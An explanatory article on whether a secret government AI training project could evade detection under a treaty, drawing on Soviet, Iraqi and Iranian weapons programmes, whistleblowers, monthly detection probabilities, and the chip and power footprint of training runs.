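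Employees may be the best source of information about a hidden model. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He thinks the people who can advance frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to interview many of them. However, a company that relied more on AI agents would need fewer employees, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

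### What weapons inspectors missed

Governments have hidden very large weapons programmes for years. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, some of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Foreign governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

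During the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same site. The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. One of its enrichment methods used huge amounts of electricity, but foreign analysts had not recognised the main plant for it, at Tarmiya, partly because the power came through underground cables.

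Iran began working on centrifuges, the machines it uses to enrich uranium, in the mid-1980s. An exile group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before the plant was operating. Iran later built a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow. American, British and French intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time before their governments exposed it in September 2009, when the plant had not yet enriched any uranium.

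These cases weaken the idea that large projects can't be hidden. The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years, and Iraq's for about a decade. Defectors, exiles and spies often did more to expose secret work than routine inspections of declared sites. The record probably also overstates how often secret programmes are discovered, since it leaves out any that never were.

A secret AI project would be easier to find than past weapons programmes in one respect, because it would depend on chips from a handful of manufacturers. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect in most other respects. It needs relatively few chips, and its other inputs leave little physical trace.

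Governments can also wrongly conclude that a secret programme exists. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it had hidden weapons of mass destruction. They found no active programme. A false alarm about AI could lead a country to abandon a treaty or attack a harmless data centre.

### How long a project must stay hidden

Iraq and Iran needed years to enrich uranium, which gave other countries many chances to notice. A secret AI project might need much less time. Suppose outsiders have a constant chance of discovering it each month:

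| Monthly chance of detection | Still hidden after 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 54% | 16% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% | 2% |
| 20% | 51% | 7% | Less than 0.1% |

If a secret project had a 10% chance of being detected each month, it would probably stay secret for three months but almost certainly not for three years. Nobody knows the real monthly chance, and it would vary, since a site is easier to notice during construction.

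Early detection matters because it can stop a project as well as expose it. The earlier 40% threshold, for a government with $200 billion to gain and $500 billion to lose, let a cheat who was caught keep the gain. Parshall uses a formula in which detection also takes the gain away, and cheating then pays only if

chance of detection < gain / (gain + penalty).

The dividing line falls to 29%. If the gain is $2 trillion, the line is at 80%. With a 10% chance of detection each month, the total chance passes 29% after a little over three months and 80% after a little over fifteen months.

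A treaty that slowed progress in chips and methods would give inspectors more time. When both improve quickly, a long training run is a waste, because someone who starts later with better chips and methods finishes first. At today's rate of progress, Parshall calculates that the longest run worth starting takes about four and a half months. If inspectors had a 10% chance of detecting it each month, such a run would have a 62% chance of staying hidden until it ended. Under a treaty that restricted research, the longest run worth starting would take about two years and have an 8% chance of staying hidden.

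A government could finish a training run sooner by using more chips, but that would make the site easier to see. On Parshall's figures, a run of 10^27 operations takes 20,000 H100s about two years and draws 32 megawatts. Finishing in six months would take 80,000 chips and nearly 130 megawatts.

Other governments would also need time to confirm what they had found and agree on a response. They could watch Fordow for years before announcing it because the plant was not yet enriching uranium. A training run lasting a few months could finish before officials agreed on what the satellite pictures showed.
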